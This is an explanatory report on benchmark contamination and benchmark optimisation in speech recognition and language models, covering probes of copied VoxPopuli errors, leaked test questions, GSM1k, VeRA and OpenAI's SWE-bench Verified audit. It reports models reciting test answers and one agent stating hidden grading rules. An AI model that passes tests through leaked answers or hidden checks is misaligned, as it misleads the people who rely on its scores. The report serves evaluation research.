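### A partial repair

For the next version, Gündüz changed several things at once. He started from the large Whisper model instead of the turbo one. He built a new 875-hour training collection, with more spontaneous speech from YouTube and no FLEURS recordings. He also averaged the weights of three copies of the model saved at different points in training, a common way to get a more stable result.

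The repaired model clearly beat the original large Whisper on new recordings from sources that had supplied training data. On one set of YouTube speech, its word error rate was 17.01%, against 20.28% for the original. On speech from outside its training pools, it was neither measurably better than the original nor, any longer, measurably worse. Its error rate on the full FLEURS test set of 715 Turkish utterances was 8.16%, against 8.26% for the original, a difference well within chance.

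That comparison is not fully independent, because Gündüz again used other FLEURS recordings to decide when to stop training. He also chose between versions of the model mainly by their scores on speech from sources in the training collection, which he admits breaks his own rule. He had no suitable Turkish data from other sources. He tested the repair in a single training run, and the leaderboard's maintainer has not scored the new model on the noisy private set. The model's size, the training data and the averaging all changed, so it is unclear which helped most.

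Gündüz then set up a public leaderboard that ranked 18 Turkish systems, once on MediaSpeech and again on FLEURS recordings with noise and compression. The two rankings were very similar overall, with a correlation of 0.94, but the MediaSpeech leader fell to fifth on the FLEURS recordings and the original large Whisper rose to second.

### The same training, two opposite results

To see whether the problem was specific to Turkish, Gündüz fine-tuned the large Whisper model on 12.5 hours of Kazakh read aloud. Word error rate (WER) fell by 1.29 points on new recordings from one of the two training sources, so a test on the model's own sources alone would have suggested that fine-tuning helped. But on a separate Kazakh collection, WER rose by 1.25 points (95% interval 0.62 to 1.87). The rise was largest on podcasts, at 4.04 points.

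He then ran the same experiment on two kinds of model. Whisper writes its transcript one piece of a word at a time, predicting each piece from the sound and the text so far. Meta's MMS labels each short slice of sound and then merges the labels into words, a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It has no component that predicts text from the text before it. Gündüz trained both models on 12.5 hours of volunteers' recordings from one Kazakh collection, then tested them on five other kinds of speech from that collection, which neither model's original training had included.

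| Kazakh speech | Whisper, change in WER (points) | MMS, change in WER (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −10.02 | −3.52 |
| Television news | +1.76 | −4.44 |
| Radio | +3.56 | −3.43 |
| Talk shows | +6.58 | −1.49 |
| Podcasts | +6.72 | −2.93 |
| All five together | +2.23 | −3.46 |

Whisper improved on formal speeches but got worse on the other four kinds of speech, most of all on relaxed conversation. MMS improved on all five. Gündüz trained each model three times with different random seeds, and the overall results hardly changed, so luck in training does not explain them.

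Gündüz favours the explanation that the part of Whisper that predicts text in sequence adapted to the wording of the training recordings, and then predicted badly when people spoke differently. The pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits others, because Whisper and MMS also differ in their original training data, in how they divide words into pieces, and in how much room they had to improve. A better test, which Gündüz did not run, would retrain only one part of Whisper at a time, or add a third kind of model that predicts text in sequence but is otherwise closer to MMS. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings evidently doesn't always harm a recogniser's performance on other recordings, and nobody can yet tell from a model's design whether it will.

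## Checking whether a speech model has learned the benchmark itself

A recogniser can do better on a benchmark than elsewhere simply because the benchmark's recordings are easier. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence of benchmark optimisation, a gain in score due to features peculiar to the benchmark rather than greater ability. They found or created places where the audio doesn't support the benchmark's reference transcript, then checked whether models produced the reference wording anyway.

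The researchers work for Hume AI, the voice company behind RW-Voice-EQ Bench. That benchmark uses private recordings, so the company would benefit if buyers trusted public benchmarks less. The researchers tested none of Hume's models and have published their scripts.

Researchers ran 11 open models on LibriSpeech and on the English part of VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. To test the models on recordings too new for any of them to have trained on, they also gathered parliamentary speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks by 14 readers who had only recently started recording.

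### Errors in the reference transcript

VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many errors because of how the dataset was built. In *VoxPopuli*, Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) used software to match the European Parliament's official transcripts, some of them incomplete, to the audio. They discarded a clip only if its transcript differed from a speech recogniser's output by more than 20% of the characters, so a short omission could easily remain in the dataset.

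In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President, I have another complaint about this procedure", but the reference transcript starts at "Mr President". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a blog post written with the AI platform Hugging Face, that six of the 11 models left out "Thank you".

To find such errors in bulk, the team compared the reference transcripts with the output of four of the models. If all four gave the same wording and it differed from the reference, the team counted the reference as wrong. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the words. When scoring one of the four, the team used errors found with the other three, since a model can't have reproduced an error that its own output was used to find.

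The researchers checked the panel's findings against transcripts that people had corrected. *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, describes how its staff reviewed 628 VoxPopuli clips by hand. In the clips that both the panel and the staff reviewed, the staff had also marked 93% of the errors that the panel found.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the reference's error instead of the correct words.

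| Model | VoxPopuli, errors found by the panel | VoxPopuli, errors marked by people | New parliamentary speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 14% | 10% |
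| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Whisper large | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors. The other five, with a WER of 6.5% or more, reproduced less than 10%. Panel membership doesn't seem to explain this gap, although four of those five were on the panel and the method might have favoured them. Whisper wasn't on the panel and reproduced the smallest share of the errors, and the gap is just as clear on the errors that people marked.

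Each copied error lowers a model's WER, which explains part of the link between low WER and high copying rates. On average, the six leading models copied 22% of the errors and the other five copied 5%. If errors affect 3% of the words, that difference lowers WER by about half a percentage point. Copying could therefore account for much of the 0.7-point gap between the weakest of the leading models and the best of the others. A perfect transcriber would have a WER of about 3% on this test, so any model that scores below that must be copying errors.

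The official transcripts of the new speeches had the same kinds of error. The leading six copied 14.5% of these errors on average and the other five copied 10.7%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 4. If the six were simply better at predicting what parliamentary transcribers write, the gap should have stayed about the same. Phi-4 is an exception because its rate hardly changed. It is unclear why most of the lower group copied more errors in the new speeches, though a higher share of false alarms from the panel would have that effect.

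### Silenced numbers

The team could also test places where the reference was right. They replaced a spoken number and the 120 milliseconds on either side with silence, then checked whether the model still wrote the number. They silenced every mention of the number in the clip and skipped the word "one", which is often easy to guess.

In one clip, a speaker discusses amendments to the 2011 draft budget. One model still wrote "2011" when the year was silenced. The speaker also mentions more than 1,600 amendments, but the reference transcript mistakenly reads "more than 1 amendments". Four models wrote "1" or "one" there, which neither the audio nor the grammar supports.

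A model may guess some numbers from the text alone. After "the European Union's", for example, "27 member states" is a likely continuation. To allow for this, Lebryk and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to the silenced number $r$ in two situations. In one it received the recording $x$ with only the number silenced, and in the other it received a completely silent clip $x_\emptyset$. The surrounding text was the same in both. They call the difference the audio lift:

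$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_\emptyset)}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

Suppose a model gives "2011" a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the silent clip and 1 in 10 with the recording. The recording makes "2011" 100 times as likely, so the lift is $\ln(100)/4$, or about 1.15.

A positive lift isn't enough to show benchmark optimisation, because the words spoken after the number may help the model to guess it. The team therefore had a synthetic voice read the same sentences, and silenced the same numbers. Cohere Transcribe's average lift fell from 1.52 on the real recordings to 0.54 with the synthetic voice, and Canary-Qwen's from 1.22 to 0.77. Whisper's rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech doesn't always lower the lift. The measure isn't fully reliable, because Qwen3-ASR's lift fell by 0.54, more than Canary-Qwen's, even though Qwen3-ASR copied few reference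 errors. Lebryk and colleagues discount that fall because Qwen3-ASR's lift was negative throughout, which means the recordings made the right number less likely.

On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models filled in 30% to 40% of the silenced numbers. The evidence from VoxPopuli is weaker, since only Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen filled in significantly more numbers in the real recordings than when a copy of a new parliamentary speaker's voice read the same sentences. But text prediction doesn't seem to explain Cohere Transcribe's result, because in one analysis it filled in 27% of all the VoxPopuli numbers and 36% of the 62 that were hardest to guess from the text.

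### Spellings that sound alike

The third probe uses words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr", while LibriSpeech's have "Mister". LibriSpeech also has "any one" in some transcripts and "anyone" in others. The researchers measure how often a model matches the reference for each spelling, and take the lower of the two figures as its "switch rate". A model that always writes "anyone" has a switch rate of 0% because it never matches "any one", while one that chooses at random has about 50% and one that always matches the reference has 100%.

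Six of the 11 models were significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", some near 90%, and eight were above 50% on "any one" and "anyone". Whisper, Phi-4 and Voxtral never wrote "Mister", so their switch rate on that pair was zero. Phi-4 thus showed no sign of the problem on that pair, but it copied 19% of the reference errors, so a model that passes one probe may still fail another.

This is the weakest of the three probes, because the words can reveal the source. A sentence about a draft budget is unlikely to come from a Victorian novel. In a LibriSpeech sentence with the old-fashioned phrase "I urged on the boys", six models wrote "any one", as the reference does. In another, about camouflage, the reference has "anyone" and only two models wrote "any one". A model could learn to pair old-fashioned prose with old-fashioned spelling without using any cue in the audio, and this would not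 harm users.

### Which cues trigger the behaviour

To find out whether the sound of a recording matters, the team used a speech generator to copy various voices and had them read the corrected transcripts. The sentence that begins "Thank you, Mr President" shows the pattern:

| Voice | Models that left out "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 of 11 |
| Copy of the same speaker's voice | 5 of 11 |
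| Copy of a new parliamentary speaker's voice | 1 of 11 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 of 11 |

Across the test set, models copied errors at broadly similar rates on the original recordings and on copies of the VoxPopuli speakers' voices, but many models copied errors at lower rates on generic voices. The words are the same in every version, so knowledge of the text alone can't explain the difference.

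The team then changed the rest of the clip but not the voice. They cut some clips down to the disputed words and one word on either side, and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of others. The table shows the share of reference errors that the six leading models reproduced.

| Model | Whole clip | Cut to the disputed words | Conversation appended | Internal pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
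| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 12% | 3% | not given |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1% |

The appended conversation removed most of the copying in five of the six models, even though it left the sound of the disputed words unchanged. Appending a VoxPopuli clip had no such effect. When the clip followed speech in the cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers, it raised the copying rate by 4 to 10 points over appending other speech in every leading model except Granite. With generic voices, the largest increase was about 2 points, so the effect seems to depend on the voice as well as on the appended speech.

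The models evidently use different cues, since moderate background noise cut Canary-Qwen's rate from 22% to 3% but left Cohere Transcribe's at 29%. Researchers sometimes make a harder test by adding noise to an old benchmark's recordings, and a model like Cohere Transcribe could keep its advantage on such a test.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that altered the models' internal activity. The team took 22 new parliamentary clips and followed each with either VoxPopuli audio or other speech. They measured how the choice changed a model's internal activity during the original clip, then removed that pattern of activity while the model transcribed VoxPopuli. For Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, this nearly eliminated the copying, while removing a random pattern had no effect. WER rose against the original references but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected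 ones, so these models could already produce more accurate transcripts than the ones used to score them. The method barely affected Phi-4, so the behaviour doesn't work in the same way in every model.

Phi-4 also detects some speech that it leaves out of its transcripts. In a set of clips that open with an audible "thank you", it never included the phrase when transcribing in English but included it 61% of the time when asked to translate the same audio into Spanish.

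House style could explain why a model leaves out "thank you", but it can't explain "more than 1 amendments". Parliamentary transcribers omit courtesies and tidy up grammar, and a parliament might want software that does the same. Lebryk and colleagues accept that using the sound of the whole recording can be legitimate. But a model that had learned the house style should also apply it to new speakers in the same parliament, and most of the leading models did so much less.

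### What the probes leave open

Nobody outside the companies that made these models knows how the behaviour arose in training. The companies may have trained heavily on VoxPopuli's training recordings, picked the version with the best benchmark score, or accidentally included test recordings in the training data.

Overlap between training and test speakers is an unlikely explanation for the copied errors. Wang and colleagues gave VoxPopuli separate speakers for training and testing, but in the version that Hugging Face distributes, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data. If models copied errors because they had learned those speakers' voices, they should copy more errors for them. The leading models copied 22% of the errors for overlapping speakers and 26% for the others. Contamination by another route remains possible, since the speeches and their transcripts are also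 on the Parliament's public website.

The amount of training data may matter. Most of the leading models were trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR, which copied far fewer errors, was trained on 40 million. A benchmark's own recordings make up a larger share of a smaller collection. But the models also differ in design, and there are only 11 of them, so this explanation needs further testing.

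It is also unclear whether fitting the benchmark makes these models worse for users. When Ayllon and colleagues tested systems on private recordings, Cohere Transcribe was among the ten best on speech over music, with a WER of 3.96%, and Canary-Qwen did comparatively well on conversation. A model can fit a benchmark closely and still recognise speech well. The probes give a reason to distrust small leads on VoxPopuli, but they don't show that the leading models are worse than the others on ordinary audio. Testing that properly would require training the same model with and without the benchmark's data and comparing the results on new recordings.

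### Leaked transcripts

Some recognisers now contain a large language model whose training data may include the test transcripts. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. The Pile contained the source books for 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test sentences (62%). It also contained 10,388 of 32,796 Common Voice sentences (32%), because Common Voice volunteers read many sentences from Wikipedia.

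Existing models trained on the Pile gave slightly higher probabilities to the leaked LibriSpeech sentences than to the others, but so did simple language models trained on neither group, so the leaked sentences were easier to predict anyway. To measure the effect of the leak, the team therefore trained pairs of language models from scratch. In each pair, only one model's training data included 82 books containing test sentences that the Pile lacked. The models trained on the books consistently gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities. Training on more text didn't dilute the effect, and including the books twice increased it.

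When the team built recognisers from these language models, the leak made little difference to the transcripts. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, the recogniser with the leak had a WER 0.44 points lower than the one without it on leaked sentences, but also 0.35 points lower on unseen sentences. On the harder test set, its WER was 0.12 points higher on the leaked sentences. The largest of these language models had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on a tenth as much text as the Pile contains, so a larger model trained on the same books several times might benefit more from the leak.

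Leaked text therefore looks like a smaller problem than the problems found with the three probes, and it can't explain them by itself. A language model that has memorised a sentence should have the same advantage whichever voice reads it, but the copying on VoxPopuli depended on the voice.

Training on the test recordings together with their transcripts is far more damaging. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) studied a test in which systems turn Swiss German speech into Standard German text. Whisper had a word error rate of about 28.6% without extra training, and 25.6% after training on 1,367 hours of other recordings. When Akeret trained it on the test set and no other Swiss German, its error rate fell to 13.88%. Phi-4, trained the same way in a preliminary run, reached 3.9%.

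Akeret concludes that the benchmark mainly rewards matching the wording its transcribers preferred, partly because models that had first trained on the dialect did worse after training on the test set. But a model that trains on the answers can learn both the preferred wording and the answers themselves. Training on half the test set and scoring on the other half would help separate the two. Akeret also says contamination inflated published scores of 17.1% and 17.5%. This is plausible for the 17.5%, since that model's description lists the test set among its training datasets. The 17.1% comes from a different test, so the experiment provides little evidence about it.

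For languages with little written material, avoiding leaks may require new text as well as new recordings. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) uses a new West Frisian speech set based on non-public text.

### Running the cheapest probe

Someone choosing an open model may not need to run their own tests, because Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab. It shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and how often it switches spelling to match a benchmark.

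For other models, Artificial Analysis has published its corrected VoxPopuli transcripts, so a tester can check for copied errors without doing any new transcription by hand:

1. Run the model once on the 628 clips.
2. Convert its output and both sets of transcripts to a common style, as for any WER.
3. Find every place where the original and corrected transcripts still differ. Leave out repeated words such as "the the", which Artificial Analysis restored but many recognisers drop as a matter of style.
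4. Count how often the model's output matches the original and how often it matches the correction. Ignore places where it matches neither.
5. Do the same for Whisper large, which matched the original in 8% of such places, and Cohere Transcribe, which did so in 52%, to have a scale for comparison.

An even quicker version compares two error rates. Suppose the corrections affect a share $e$ of the words, and the model matches the original in a share $p$ of those places and the correction in the rest. Its WER should then fall by about

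$$e(1-2p)$$

when the tester switches to the corrected transcripts. If $e$ is 6%, a model with $p$ = 8% improves by 5.0 points, while one with $p$ = 52% gets worse by 0.2. Artificial Analysis found that correcting the transcripts lowered WER by 3.5 points on average and by 5.1 for Whisper. Google's Chirp 2 was the only model to get worse, by 1.4 points. That is a reason to examine its output, but not proof of benchmark optimisation, because a model that tidies up everybody's speech would also lose points on strictly word-for-word transcripts.

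To check whether the copying is a general habit or a response to the benchmark, the tester can take the clips where the model copied an error, add eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end and run them again. If the correct words now appear, the model could already transcribe them. Shortened clips are also worth trying, because Granite's copying rate barely changed with the added conversation but fell from 21% to 12% when the team shortened the clips.

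## Checking language models for leaked questions and training aimed at the test

Developers of image classifiers could keep test images out of training by storing them in a separate folder. Developers of language models train on much of the public web, so a tester can't assume that a published question is new to a model. The leaked speech transcripts were a mild case of this problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on school and university subjects, are widely available online. It adds that this doesn't prove any model has memorised them.

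### Searching the training text

A developer can search the training data for the benchmark's text, usually by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word pieces. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a set of open language models, indexed every 8-gram in its benchmark questions and looked for them in each training document. It gave rare 8-grams more weight than common ones and required a closer match for short questions than for long ones. It scanned for 208 benchmarks and removed the matching documents for the 18 on which it reports results.

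In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. At that rate, a collection of ten million documents would contain 2,600 matching documents, more than the number of questions in many benchmarks.

The search misses any question that somebody has reworded or translated. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveys the search methods that seven leading developers have disclosed, all of which compare wording rather than meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is practical for a training set this small but much harder for a crawl of the web.

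### Testing for memorised wording

Outsiders who can't see the training data can still check for leaked questions by testing the model. One approach measures the probability the model assigns to the exact text of a test question, since training on a text raises that probability. But developers usually train on each text only once, among a vast number of others, and *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that most earlier methods fail under these conditions. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), such tests also become unreliable when the leak occurs during reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to predict the text.

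Another approach hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that the models could sometimes infer the hidden part from patterns in the options. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, for example, a model can guess 40 without having seen the question before.

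The most convincing evidence of a leak is a model reproducing test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models before any training to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options or context and the reference answer.

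Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the misspelling "examble", while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1%. Even this strict test can raise false alarms. For all four models, 13% to 14% of WinoGrande appeared to have leaked into the training data, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other.

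The researchers then recomputed the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first to last of the four models. The recomputed scores penalise leakage rather than estimate ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The table shows three of ERNIE's results, with the last column calculated from the others.

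| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the leaked questions and 86% of the others, a gap of six points. The true inflation could be larger, since the other questions may also have been in the training data even though the model didn't recite them.

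A model's output can also include hidden grading rules. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents carry out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the result. According to an automatic judge, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the tests check, although the task didn't mention them. A trained musician might have guessed those ranges, so the difference between the two models is better evidence than this example.

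### Writing new questions of the same kind

Newly written questions can measure how much a score falls without any access to the training data. The best-known study of this kind is now history. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, described GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to resemble GSM8K, which OpenAI had released in 2021. The team, at the data company Scale AI, took these steps:

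1. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one needing the same number of steps. Nobody used a language model.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived.
3. After a further quality check, they discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

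They then checked the match in ways that hadn't guided the selection. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two older models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy was up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The strongest models of the time, including the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. With test sets of this size and accuracies near 80%, chance can move the difference by about three points either way. A two-point drop in one model could therefore be chance, but chance is a less likely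 explanation when almost every model in a family does worse.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of these falls. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's text tended to have larger falls, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral assigned the text the lowest and highest probabilities in the study, yet had similar falls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on problems resembling GSM8K, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

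*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* offers two explanations for why the strongest models' scores fell only slightly. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The paper favours the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd if the company had filtered the data for that model alone. Even models whose scores fell could do more than recite memorised answers. Phi-2's score fell by six points, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

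### Altering old questions

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest current equivalent of GSM1k, but it uses programs instead of human writers. A language model turns each benchmark question into a template and two programs, one that picks new values and one that computes the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes "Alice has *n* apples and gives *k* to Bob", with the answer *n − k*. The second program must reproduce the original answer when given the original values. Experts also solved all 220 items derived from competition problems and found no errors.

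The team tested 16 leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for secondary-school students, average accuracy fell from 84.5% on the original problems to 70.3% on the new versions, and every model did worse. On the 2025 AIME, which had been public for less time, average accuracy fell half as much. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, which is widely known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is as hard as the AIME but less widely known.

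The two unchanged benchmarks make it unlikely that rewriting simply made the questions harder. But the AIME result rests on only 30 original problems, and all 16 models answered the same new versions, so a few unusually hard ones would have lowered every score. GSM1k found that the strongest models' scores did not fall on arithmetic they had mastered. Taken at face value, the AIME result limits that encouraging finding, because models equally strong for their time scored lower on new versions of problems near the limit of their ability.

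*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies the same check to programming, comparing two models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions that had slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

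Changing the numbers in a question can detect a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has learned to solve that particular problem with any numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue for human-written questions on related grounds, because new numbers in old problems cover only a tiny part of the range of problems that a benchmark is supposed to represent.

### Using questions dated after training

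A question written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data. Annual exams supply such questions, so researchers don't have to write them. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' scores on India's engineering entrance exams from 2019 to 2024 with their scores on the May 2025 exam. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 exam, OpenAI's o3 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower, while the open models scored slightly higher.

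The 2025 set has 190 questions, so a score near 80% has a 95% interval of about six points either way, and none of these falls is clearly beyond chance. Exams also vary in difficulty from year to year. The tester has to know when training ended, including any later fine-tuning, and the questions stop being new as soon as developers train the next model. A new question can closely resemble old ones, so the check doesn't measure how much a model has practised that kind of exam.

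### When models have practised the type of task

A developer can raise a model's score without using any test questions, for instance by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. It can produce a real skill but, as Hardt warned, it also distorts comparisons between models.

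They compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. For a model with accuracy $A$, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \text{noise}$$

Here $C$ is the computing used in training and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c_e$ marks the point where more computing begins to help, and $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

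Then they gave every model the same extra training before testing it. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

| Test | Newer models' lead before the extra training (points) | Size of the gap after it (points) |
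|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows help distinguish practice from leakage. In their usual form, ARC and HellaSwag don't list the options; the tester measures which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that form, but they led by more than 11 points on the same questions when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. Practice with multiple choice can explain this much more easily than memorised questions can. The gap on MMLU also nearly vanished when the researchers stopped listing its options.

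Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training aimed at the test to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, the researchers would rather prepare every model equally than try to police what developers train on.

This result concerns base models from 2024 or earlier, compared at equal training compute. A buyer who won't train the model further may rightly prefer one already trained on the kind of task being tested. Newer models were also often smaller for the same training compute, and so cheaper to run.

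Preparing models equally for a test requires suitable training questions, which many tests lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead use the test questions without their answers. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on one solved example. They then have it answer each test question many times and reward it for agreeing with its most common answer.

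On mathematics tests, models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning originally led a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math, by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same preparation, reinforcement learning on hundreds of mathematics problems, the average lead nearly vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, the preparation resembles the training that produced some of the fine-tuned models, so it may also have taught the base model to reason better. Scores on held-out questions stayed close to those on the questions used for preparation, which rules out simple memorisation but not improved reasoning.

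### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Leaked answers can raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, while faulty tests can lower it. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code. Its solution must pass hidden tests taken from the change the project's developers made. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened an older one for unfair tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

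In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew that support. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

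- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that the task never mentioned. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other name for that function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests also cover two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

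These faults affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that neither guessed nor remembered the missing details could score at most about 84%, even if every other task were sound. The best models already scored close to that.

Leakage of test questions into training data raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task to try to get them to reveal details they could have learned only in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one official fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases.

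A model that remembers the official fix can pass a faulty test because it knows details that the task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points of its score. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't state, and it recalled which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Without such knowledge, GPT-5.2 might still have fixed the bugs but failed the tests, which also reject correct fixes. OpenAI's evidence shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points each gained. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, which would have let others recompute scores using only the sound ones.

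As of September 2026, Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the official fix during the test. Neither precaution affects what the model remembers from training. The group had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, well below the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit. In Epoch AI's longer review, Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk as high and say that most tasks are simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

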